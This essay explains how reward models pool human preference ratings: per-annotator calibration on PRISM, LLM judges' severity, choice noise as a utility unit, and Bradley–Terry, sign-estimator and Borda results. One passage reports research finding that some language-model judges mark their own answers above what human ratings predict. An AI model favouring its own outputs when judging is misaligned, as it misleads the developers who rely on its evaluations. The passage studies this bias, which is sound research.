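Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the annotators' fitted values. In the wellbeing study by Benjamin and colleagues, people's estimated stretches had a spread of about 0.38 and a typical error of about 0.27. This implies a true variance of about 0.38² − 0.27² = 0.07, roughly the same as V, so even after 18 calibration questions, a person's own estimate would get only about half the weight.

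Partial pooling also makes it safer to convert ratings to a common scale, which involves dividing by the stretch. If an annotator's own stretch is 0.1 and the average is 1, a 10-point gap between two ratings becomes 100 points on the common scale. With partial pooling at ω = 0.5, the estimated stretch is 0.55 and the gap becomes about 18 points.

### The PRISM ratings

PRISM has many ratings per person but very few shared items. Kirk and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the populations of Britain and the United States. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial.

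Participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four language models. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, which gave two answers to each further message. The organisers told the models to keep answers under about 50 words and gave participants no definition of a good answer. The study collected 68,371 rated answers, about 46 per participant, and linked each one to the participant's anonymous ID and survey responses.

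Participants in PRISM chose their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same answer. A low average could mean that someone is strict, asked hard questions, or received answers from weaker models, since the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models. Some participants asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, and still had different preferences. Differences in scale use are therefore only part of the disagreement.

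### Testing partial pooling on PRISM

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) handles the lack of shared items by using a reward model's score for each answer as the item score. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which is partial pooling with τ² estimated from the data. The method trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons, fits a line from the model's scores to each annotator's ratings, and then moves each line's stretch and offset towards the population averages. These adjustments don't change the reward model.

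The lines now share a scale only to the extent that the reward model is right about which answers are better. The main reward model, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, correctly predicted 64% of comparisons made by people outside its training data.

Raj fitted lines for 1,394 annotators with at least six ratings each, and tested them by repeatedly hiding a fifth of each annotator's ratings and predicting those from the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) in points on the slider.

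| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with partial pooling (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from treating annotators separately, and partial pooling added another 0.4 points. Predictions were still off by about 23 points, so using a separate line for each annotator explains only a small part of the reward model's error.

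The offset mattered much more than the stretch. Partial pooling of offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for stretches alone. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so they contained no information about the answers. Much of the gain therefore comes from learning whether a person tends to rate high or low. That helps when annotators rate different outputs, but Ana and Ben's disagreement about X and Y depended on stretch, and PRISM provides much weaker evidence for estimating stretch.

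Ratings from the same conversation tend to be alike, which makes a randomly hidden fifth of them easier to predict. When Raj hid whole conversations instead, the improvement fell to 5.88%. A rival method, P-GenRM, which sorts users into learned types, achieved an 8.13% improvement on this harder test but needs extra computation whenever it scores an answer. When PEBS predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, it reduced the error by 7.55%, so people's scales seem fairly stable over a session.

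Raj repeated the experiment on PluriHarms, which contains 15,000 ratings by 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts are. Adjusting both offsets and stretches reduced the error by 9.66%, but adjusting only one of them made predictions worse, unlike on PRISM. On a third dataset, of ratings grouped by author, the gain was just 1.21%.

Estimating an annotator's own line helps only when they have given enough ratings. With no ratings, PEBS uses the population's line. With about three, it does worse than that line, and it starts to do better at five. Separate lines without partial pooling need 20 ratings to match the population's line. Raj therefore recommends using the population's line until an annotator has given at least five ratings.

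Demographic information is a poor substitute for those ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a statistically reliable link to an annotator's line, and it explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets.

### Why each annotator's order stays the same

PEBS cannot improve predictions of which of two answers an annotator will prefer. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 2. The population's line, with a stretch of 5 and an offset of 60, predicts ratings of 65 and 70. The annotator's own line, with a stretch of 6 and an offset of 40, predicts 46 and 52. The second answer has the higher predicted rating on both lines, as it will on any line with a positive stretch. Only one of the 1,394 annotators had a negative stretch after partial pooling, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the correction.

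Using the annotator's own line can still make the predicted ratings much more accurate. If the annotator actually rates the two answers 45 and 50, the population's line is off by 20 points on both, while the annotator's own line is off by 1 point on the first and 2 on the second.

Stretch also affects the confidence of a prediction. Doubling an annotator's stretch doubles the gap between two predicted ratings, which changes the Bradley–Terry probability that one answer is preferred but not which answer is predicted to win. On PRISM, PEBS improved the standard measure of how well these probabilities fit people's choices by 5.7% on average, but the median improvement was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of annotators with unusual offsets. That is hard to reconcile with the standard formula, in which an offset cancels when one person compares two answers.

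Converting Ben's ratings changes how much they count relative to Ana's, so the pooled results can change even though each annotator's order stays the same. But the new weighting isn't necessarily fair just because a line predicts Ben's ratings well. Raj did not test whether the corrected averages are closer to what people value.

Raj tested the correction in training by relabelling PRISM's comparisons with corrected scores and training new language models on them. Accuracy on new people's comparisons rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The correction doesn't change the order of each annotator's scores, though, so relabelling with uncorrected scores might have helped as much. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, training broke down with uncorrected scores, but not with corrected ones, once the language model had drifted far enough from its starting point.

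### Where the correction fails

PEBS made predictions much worse with some reward models in a test on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset does not identify individual annotators, so Raj treated the five qualities as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for the base model Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B.

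Both of the failing reward models gave nearly every answer one of a few similar scores, so there was little variation to fit a line to. When Raj trained them on verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by more than 40%. This test also used five qualities in place of five people. On real annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS improved predictions with all three reward models that Raj tried. Still, anyone using PEBS should first check that the reward model's scores vary.

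The type of rating also matters. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the gain, based on the variance between annotators, the noise and the number of ratings per person. Its forecasts were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with finely graded scores. On MultiPref, where annotators chose among five ordered options, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The method assumes normally distributed noise, which five coarse options do not fit. A Rasch-type model would suit such data better.

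Predictions can get worse for some annotators even when they improve on average. On PRISM, PEBS predicted ratings better than the single shared line for 1,002 people and worse for 392 (28.1%). Results varied most among people with few ratings.

This matters most for small groups that really use the scale differently. Suppose everyone in such a group has a true stretch of 9, while the population average is 5. If they have rated few items, partial pooling might put them all near 6. These estimates are all too low, so averaging over the group's members does not cancel the errors. Converting the group's ratings with too small a stretch would exaggerate their preferences. For a group with an unusually small true stretch, pooling would overestimate the stretch and so understate their preferences. Raj recommends checking minority annotators separately whenever a decision depends on unusual people.

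Learning more about individuals may also do little to improve the finished model. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to several language models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model trained on their own earlier preferences to the untuned version, but only slightly preferred it to one trained on everyone's pooled preferences. The experiment concerned individual tastes rather than scales, so it is only indirect evidence about corrections like PEBS.

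### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs. One such judge can rate every item, which solves the overlap problem and makes partial pooling almost unnecessary, but these judges differ in severity just as human annotators do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have revealed the 219-point difference.

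As with PRISM, correcting the offset alone gave most of the improvement that fitting a line did. The judges' average error was 191 points before any correction. Sunkavalli reduced it to 167 by estimating each judge's offset from 10 essays with human marks, and to 160 by using 100 essays. Fitting a line to the 100 essays reduced the error to 154, but the difference between 160 and 154 is too small to distinguish from chance.

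The remaining errors were large enough to matter. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

A judge's severity can also change. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rewording the English instructions in a second set of tests changed which judges were strictest. An estimated offset therefore applies only to the model version and instructions used to estimate it.

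A judge may also be more lenient towards some outputs than others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models favour their own answers. A judge that gives its own answers high marks could be biased or could write better answers, and we can't tell which from its marks alone. The study therefore collected human ratings of the same 5,364 answers and fitted an offset and a stretch for each judge relative to those ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still marked their own answers higher than the fit predicted, while Llama 3 8B marked its own lower.

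Estimates of quality can still depend heavily on the choice of judges after a model adjusts for differences in severity. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters' scores for 1,600 news summaries and another to 17 language models' scores for the same summaries. Each set of quality estimates was fairly reliable, but the correlation between them was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 with just the three human experts and the seven largest language models.

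## The case for choice noise as a common unit

Annotators who only choose between two outputs give no ratings to convert to a common scale. Their choices can still yield scores with a unit, because people are not perfectly consistent. Someone who would pick X over Y nine times in ten seems to see a bigger difference than someone who would do so six times in ten. Defenders of this approach use the randomness in people's choices to measure how strong their preferences are, and some argue that it can serve as a common unit for different people.

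### How inconsistent choices produce a unit

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of a choice from the gap between two scores. Turned around, it gives the gap from the chance. If annotators choose the better item with probability p, then

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of choices that go to the better item | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 1.00 |
| 88% | 2.00 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
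| 100% | Infinite |

Score gaps add up, so researchers can test the scale. If annotators choose X over Y 73% of the time and Y over Z 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so X should lead Z by 2 and win 88% of the time. If X beat Z only 75% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry scores would fit all three rates.

Without noise there would be no unit. If everyone always chose X over Y, the choices would show the order but not the size of the gap, and the fitted gap would grow without limit. Strong preferences are hard to measure for the same reason. With a gap of 5, about 7 choices in 1,000 go to the worse output, and with a gap of 10, about 1 in 22,000. A few dozen choices cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would need intermediate outputs that link X to Y through a series of smaller gaps.

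When annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero, but the gaps between scores still share a unit. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and the answers to another score 1 and −1. We cannot tell from the choices which prompt received the better answers, but we can tell that the gap is larger on the second prompt, as long as choices are equally noisy on both.

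Liu and colleagues explain how the arbitrary zeros arise inside a reward model. In a simple version, the model scores an answer with a learned weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. A feature that has the same value for every answer to a prompt, such as the prompt's topic, cancels out of every comparison, so the choices don't determine its weight. The trained model still scores every answer, but annotators' choices don't determine the average score for each prompt.

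Scores with an arbitrary constant for each prompt but a shared unit across prompts have the same structure as utilities with unit comparability between people. If a gap of 1 meant the same for every person, adding up gains and losses across people would make sense.

### Just-noticeable differences

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed such a unit in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). Psychologists of his time were measuring how far a stimulus must change before a person notices. Edgeworth applied the idea to pleasure, taking as a first principle that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". On this principle, if one pleasure is three times as many noticeable steps above zero as another, one person enjoying the first counts as much as three people enjoying the second for the same length of time.

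Edgeworth argued that total happiness is greatest when people who get more pleasure from the same resources receive more of them. He therefore thought equal shares were right only among people with equal capacity for pleasure, and he assumed that this capacity was higher in people he considered more evolved.

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a version for rankings in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings* (1952). They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of preference, and treated a move of one level as equally important for everyone.

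Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that ordinary choices already contain the information needed for such a unit. They use an example from Luce, who pointed out that nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, nobody would care how much sugar was in their coffee. People must therefore have a threshold, written δ, and prefer x to y only when

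u(x) − u(y) > δ

Psychologists usually set the threshold at the smallest difference that a person identifies correctly 75% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a gap of 1.10.

Counting thresholds shows how strong a preference is. Suppose a person prefers x to y by between four and five thresholds, and y to z by between one and two. Every utility function that fits this person's choices with the same threshold makes the first gap larger than the second.

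To compare people, Argenziano and Gilboa add an ethical axiom. When a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if that person notices an improvement, and should be indifferent if the person notices no difference. Society has a threshold of its own, so an improvement of one threshold for Ana, with nothing else changed, must be exactly one threshold for society. The same goes for Ben. When everyone's gains and losses come in whole thresholds, society must therefore rank outcomes by

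u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

Using choice noise as the common unit gives more weight to people with small thresholds. Argenziano and Gilboa think this weighting matches widely shared moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, while another driver does not. A starving person notices a dollar's worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day does not notice an extra dollar.

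In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Ng explains a different way to derive the same sum, which he first published in 1975. Under his axiom, a change makes society better off if half the population prefers it and the other half cannot notice any loss. It follows that if half the people gain an amount just too small to notice and the other half lose the same amount, social welfare stays the same.

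Combining two such changes shows why this leads to a sum. Suppose there are four people. The first change helps Ana and Ben and hurts Cara and Dan, and the second helps Ana and Cara and hurts Ben and Dan. Together, the changes leave Ben and Cara where they started, Ana two units better off and Dan two units worse off. Since neither change affects social welfare, moving two units from Dan to Ana doesn't either. The same argument works for any two people, so social welfare depends only on the total.

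Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom would justify taking a cent from people who don't notice and giving it to people who do, which they think involves deception. Their own axiom avoids this because it applies only when one person's situation changes, but they acknowledge that it implicitly equates one person's threshold with another's. Robbins denied that we could compare two people's satisfaction by observation, and neither axiom proves him wrong. Experiments can show how many noticeable steps Ana and Ben each gain, but not that Ana's steps matter as much as Ben's.

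### Why carelessness can look like indifference

Pooling annotators' choices in noise units also requires everyone to be equally reliable. A more general formula gives each annotator an inverse temperature, written γ, which measures how closely their choices follow their utilities:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(γ[u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With a high γ, even a small difference in utility leads to a nearly certain choice, and with γ near 0, choices are close to coin flips. The choices reveal only the product of γ and the utility gap, so two very different annotators can behave in exactly the same way:

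| | γ | Utility gap | Product | Chance of choosing the preferred output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator, mild preference | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Careless annotator, strong preference | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

More data would not separate an annotator's γ from the scale of their utilities, because multiplying γ by any positive number and dividing all the utilities by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The standard model avoids this problem by setting γ to 1 for everyone, and so assumes that all annotators are equally noisy.

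If that assumption is wrong, the pooled result can be too. Suppose Ana prefers X by 1 unit of utility and chooses carefully, with a γ of 2. Ben prefers Y by 3 units, but he is tired and has a γ of 0.5. In noise units, Ana's preference is 2 and Ben's is 1.5, so X wins. In utility, Y wins by 3 to 1.

### Models that share one set of scores

If researchers assume that all annotators have the same utilities, they can estimate the annotators' relative reliability. Suppose Ana chooses the better of two outputs 88% of the time and Ben chooses it 73% of the time. The products of γ and the utility gap are then 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and since the gap is the same for both, Ana's γ must be twice Ben's. The choices determine only this ratio, because γ values of 2 and 1 with a gap of 1 fit them as well as values of 4 and 2 with a gap of 0.5.

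Xie and colleagues' model for combining annotators' comparisons works this way. They can fix the scale by making the annotators' γ values average 1, and the zero by making the item scores average 0. They prove that if annotators differ in γ, estimating these differences gives more precise item scores in large samples than ignoring them. This is because annotators with lower γ are less consistent, so their choices provide less information. For two nearly equal items, the information in a choice is proportional to γ², so an annotator with half the γ of another needs about four times as many comparisons to provide as much.

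Xie and colleagues intend the method for questions with a true answer, such as which delivery route takes the most effort. They argue that couriers disagree about this because their expertise differs, not because they want different things.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model unreliable annotators differently. Each annotator makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

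P(x preferred to y) = q × σ(score of x − score of y) + (1 − q) × ½

An annotator with a q of 0.6 picks the better item at most 80% of the time, however obvious the difference, but an annotator with a low γ will still almost always pick it when the gap is large enough. Very easy pairs can therefore help distinguish annotators who aren't paying attention from those who find small differences hard to see.

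Aczel and colleagues tested the model on people's comparisons of images from 28 compression systems. They drew 10,000 random samples of the annotators and checked how often each method's top-ranked system was also first on the official leaderboard of an image-compression contest.

| Annotators included | Equal reliability assumed | Reliability estimated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| Only those who passed checks of eyesight and screen quality | 98.9% | 99.9% |

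Estimating reliability made a large difference when unreliable annotators were included, but screening them out beforehand worked almost as well. The rest of the ranking hardly changed. With all annotators included, its rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.921 under both methods.

Annotators who agreed more with the final ranking had higher estimated reliability, with a correlation of 0.55 among 50 screened annotators and 0.72 among 62 in the unscreened data. Aczel and colleagues take this as support for the model. But the model estimates reliability from each annotator's agreement with everyone else, so some correlation is inevitable, and a careful annotator with unusual tastes would also get a low score.

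### Negative trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow an annotator's γ, which they call trust, to be negative. When trust is near 0, the annotator's choices have little effect on the model, and when it is negative, the model reverses them. Someone who always picks the worse item is as informative as someone who always picks the better one, once the model has learned to reverse their choices.

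In a test of this method, simulated robots learned from four simulated annotators, one of whom systematically gave reversed answers. On one task that involved moving objects, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time with this method. Its success rate stayed near zero with a standard method that weighted all four annotators equally, and reached 100% when it was trained on the true reward.

Allowing negative trust makes the direction of the scores ambiguous. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value changes no predicted choice, so we cannot tell from the data whether three of four annotators are honest or only the fourth is. The method therefore starts with equal scores and equal trust, which lets the majority set the direction early in training. In simpler simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who reversed their answers,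 and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three who reversed theirs.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the scores are fixed, except for their zero, unit and sign, if the data overlap enough. Comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items. Annotators must also be connected, directly or through other annotators, by pairs that both have judged and whose items differ in score. The proof does not cover the robot tests, because the annotators there judged no pairs in common. Their data were connected only because one neural network learned from all of it.

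All the annotators in these experiments were simulated, and the reversed answers were wrong by design. With real preferences, the method could misrepresent a minority. If three annotators like long answers and a fourth consistently prefers short ones, the method may give the fourth negative trust. The model would then count each short answer this person chose as evidence for long ones.

### A temperature for each group

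In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort judgements by the values behind them and learn separate scores and a separate temperature for each group. The model divides the score gap by the temperature, so a higher temperature means noisier choices.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons from Anthropic. It predicted 64% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for a model that ignored the groups. Its probabilities were also more accurate. The researchers fitted a line relating predicted probabilities to actual choices in each group, whose slope should be 1. The average slope was 1.00 with the new method and 1.13 without groups, so the simpler model was not confident enough.

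In these results, a group's low temperature is not evidence that it has stronger preferences than other groups. Each group has its own scores, so doubling a group's temperature and all its score gaps leaves the predictions unchanged. This is not a problem for predicting choices. The method also changed both the scores and the temperatures, so the improvement may not come from the temperatures at all.

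### Attention, expertise and strength of preference

The main objection to using noise as a common unit is that it favors people who notice differences, whether or not they care about them. Argenziano and Gilboa themselves give the example of a connoisseur and a novice sharing two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur can perceive many steps of quality between the bottles and the novice only a few, so counting noticeable differences gives the connoisseur the better bottle.

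Argenziano and Gilboa agree that this seems unfair, and suggest this is because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, while the connoisseur may have learned only by being able to afford it. They therefore extend the example to two periods and let people become more sensitive as they drink more good wine. Giving the novice some now can then increase the total number of noticeable differences, because the novice will get more out of good wine later. The reply works only if people can learn to notice more and have time to benefit.

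Similarly, suppose two annotators, an experienced programmer and a beginner, compare two explanations of a software bug. The programmer notices small differences and chooses consistently. The beginner depends more on a good explanation but struggles to tell the two apart, so the beginner's choices are close to random. Giving the programmer more weight makes sense when judging which explanation is more accurate, but when judging which would help users more, it may favor the person who needs a good explanation less.

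The same person's weight can also change for reasons unrelated to the outputs. An annotator who gets tired by evening would seem to care less about everything then. In a study like the one on image compression, a better screen could make someone's preferences look stronger.

A defender of the unit could answer that people tend to pay more attention when they have more at stake, so consistency may partly reflect strength of preference. To help correct for careless clicking, researchers could also measure attention separately by including pairs in which one output is obviously better, such as a correct answer and a garbled one. But an annotator who passes every such test may still struggle to tell two good answers apart, even when the difference would matter a lot to them.

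## What one reward model learns from many people's comparisons

Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons, without using any record of who made which choice. Even if we accept choice noise as a common unit, so that it makes sense to average different people's utilities, the fitted scores can rank outputs differently from the averages.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show this with a population that must choose whether to have some option or go without it. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from the option and the other 30% lose 3 units. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the option makes people worse off on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who gain from it choose it 73.1% of the time, and people who lose from it choose it 4.7% of the time. In total, it wins

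0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

of comparisons. A single model fitted to these choices gives the option a score of ln(0.526 / 0.474) = 0.10 and therefore prefers it.

Even if the 30% lost 100 units each, lowering the average to −29.3, the option would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Someone who loses 3 units already rejects the option almost every time, so a larger loss would barely change their choices.

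The noise in people's choices carries some information about strength. A simple majority vote would choose the option if more than 50% of people gained from it. The fitted model prefers it only if more than 66% gain, which is closer to the 75% needed for the average to be positive. The model wrongly prefers the option when the share is between 66% and 75%.

### Why decisive people count for less

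The same thing happens when a reward model scores answers on several features, such as accuracy and brevity. We can describe each person by a list of numbers that gives the utility they get from one unit of each feature. To recover average utility, the model would have to learn the average of these lists.

Aouad and colleagues prove that standard fitting learns a weighted average instead, at least when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average, over all pairs of answers, of

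p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the person picks a given answer from the pair. This is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to pick either answer, 0.20 at 73%, and only 0.01 at 99%. People who choose decisively therefore get less weight.

Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that the people who care most keep some influence, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that the method ignores them. Once a person's preferences are very strong, doubling their strength roughly halves the person's weight. Weight times strength then stays about the same, so the person's influence levels off. In the first example, the 30% who lose from the option therefore keep some influence, but it stops growing with their loss.

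We can't tell reliability from strength of preference using choices alone, so some decisive annotators may be careful rather than strongly opinionated. Giving decisive annotators less weight could then partly correct for the advantage careful people have when we measure utility in noise units.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a related result by making small changes to the weight of each source of training data. After standard fitting, the effects of these changes on total welfare average to zero across sources. If the weights maximized total welfare, each source's effect would be zero.

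### The sign estimator

Standard fitting chooses scores that predict, as closely as possible, the percentage of people who choose each answer. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which instead chooses scores that rank the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible. A choice that goes against the model's ranking counts as one error, however large the gap between the scores.

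The method recovers the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for each person who values an answer more than average, another values it less than average by the same amount. Suppose half of all people gain 4 units from choosing one answer over another and half lose 2. The average gain is 1, and each person is 3 units above or below it. The first answer wins 55% of comparisons, so most choices favor the answer with the higher average utility. This is always true under symmetry, because an average gain of zero produces an even split, and increasing everyone's gain by the same amount raises the share of wins.

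Standard fitting can get average preferences wrong even when people's preferences are symmetric around the average. In the paper's counterexample, answers differ on two features, say accuracy and brevity. Half of all people gain 2 units of utility from each unit of accuracy and lose 1 from each unit of brevity. The other half don't care about accuracy and gain 1 from each unit of brevity. On average, a unit of accuracy is worth 1 and a unit of brevity is worth 0. But people who care only about brevity choose less decisively and so get more weight. As a result, standard fitting assigns brevity about 23% of the value it assigns accuracy, while the sign estimator, given enough data, assigns it zero.

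However, the sign estimator would not correct the first example, because disagreement there is not symmetric. The people who gain are 1.2 units above the average, and those who lose are 2.8 below it. The option wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator prefers it too.

Aouad and colleagues tested both methods on 200 simulated people. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another. The 43,834 pairs of responses came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a list of 2,880 feature values to each simulated person and treated the average of these lists as the truth.

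The angle between the true list and the fitted one was 63° with standard fitting and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relationship. The sign estimator reduced the share of pairs that the model put in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%, and from 18% to 11% when the researchers increased the variance in people's utilities twelvefold. It also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a model to each, even though that method could use information about who made each choice.

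These people did not meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can help without it. But one language model produced all their preferences, and real annotators may disagree less symmetrically. The bound on the method's error also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard estimates.

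### The link to the Borda count

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from a mixed population can rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens if annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score. The model then ranks each answer by how often annotators prefer it to the others.

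The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, every answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If an answer had won more comparisons in total than the model predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so answers with more actual wins get higher scores. The researchers also add a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change this order.

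Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this order matches average utility if people's disagreement about each answer follows the same distribution, such as a normal one, and is unrelated to their disagreement about other answers. The two orders can differ when a minority has much more at stake, as the screen-reader users did. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read it.

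The Borda order can also favour answers that few people like much. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

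The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model ranks it first. Groups A and C each prefer it to the short summary by 1 unit, and together they slightly outweigh group B, which prefers the short one by 3.

Because the score depends on wins against other answers, it also depends on which answers annotators see most often. In another of the paper's examples, half of all people value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best. The model scores the second answer highest if the third makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see and the other two share the rest equally. If the third makes up 4%, the model scores the first answer highest. More data would not correct this, since the example assumes unlimited comparisons.

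Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating each question's response options as the items to rank. They estimated how much different groups valued each option and calculated Borda scores for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling to other options was enough to change the ranking. The estimates rely on a model of how people choose survey answers, so the results are evidence about realistic patterns of disagreement more than about AI outputs.

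Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, so annotators who want to influence a model may gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite answer below answers they like less.

### Different populations, identical comparisons

No method can always correctly rank options by their average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who choose without noise, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices.

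The option that won 52.6% of comparisons shows why, because it would also win 52.6% in a population where everybody gained 0.10 units from it. If each person makes only one choice, the data from the two populations look the same. But the average gain is −0.2 in the first population and 0.10 in the second, so any method that gets the average right for one must get it wrong for the other.

Knowing that two choices came from the same person helps tell the populations apart. If everyone compares the options twice, with independent noise each time, about 50% of people in the uniform population choose the same option twice. In the divided population about 70% do, because most people have a clear preference. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people's utilities vary, and then adjust the training of the language model. The adjustment brings the result closer to average utility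 but is only approximate.

With more information, an exact method is possible. Suppose a developer can ask one person of every type to judge each pair, and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Then

chance that all prefer X / chance that all prefer Y = exp(sum of everyone's utility gains from X over Y)

so unanimous choices reveal the total, and hence the average. In the divided population, seven people out of ten gain 1 and three lose 3, for a total of −2. Unanimous choices therefore go against the option about 7.4 times as often as they favour it. But ten such people would agree only about once in 10,000 attempts.

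Shirali and colleagues tried this with three simulated types of people who preferred answers of different lengths. The reward model ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the same order as the true average, up from 89.6% with standard training. They also prove that with more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly on such choices can be guaranteed to find the right answer eventually only if it discards every case of disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these cases, but requires more computation and enough data on each type.

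### How much average utility a method can lose

Some error is unavoidable, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how large it can be. The paper measures the error by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If a method has a distortion of 2, some populations could have had about twice the average utility they got.

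In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same inverse temperature, β (written γ in the general choice formula). They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. The table also shows their upper bound for RLHF when the language model can move as far as it likes from its starting point.

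| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse, because they show less about how strong a preference is. The unavoidable factor is the ratio of the choice curve's slope for tiny differences in utility to its average slope for differences up to 1. As β grows, the curve becomes steep near zero and flat elsewhere, so weak preferences affect the results far more than their size justifies.

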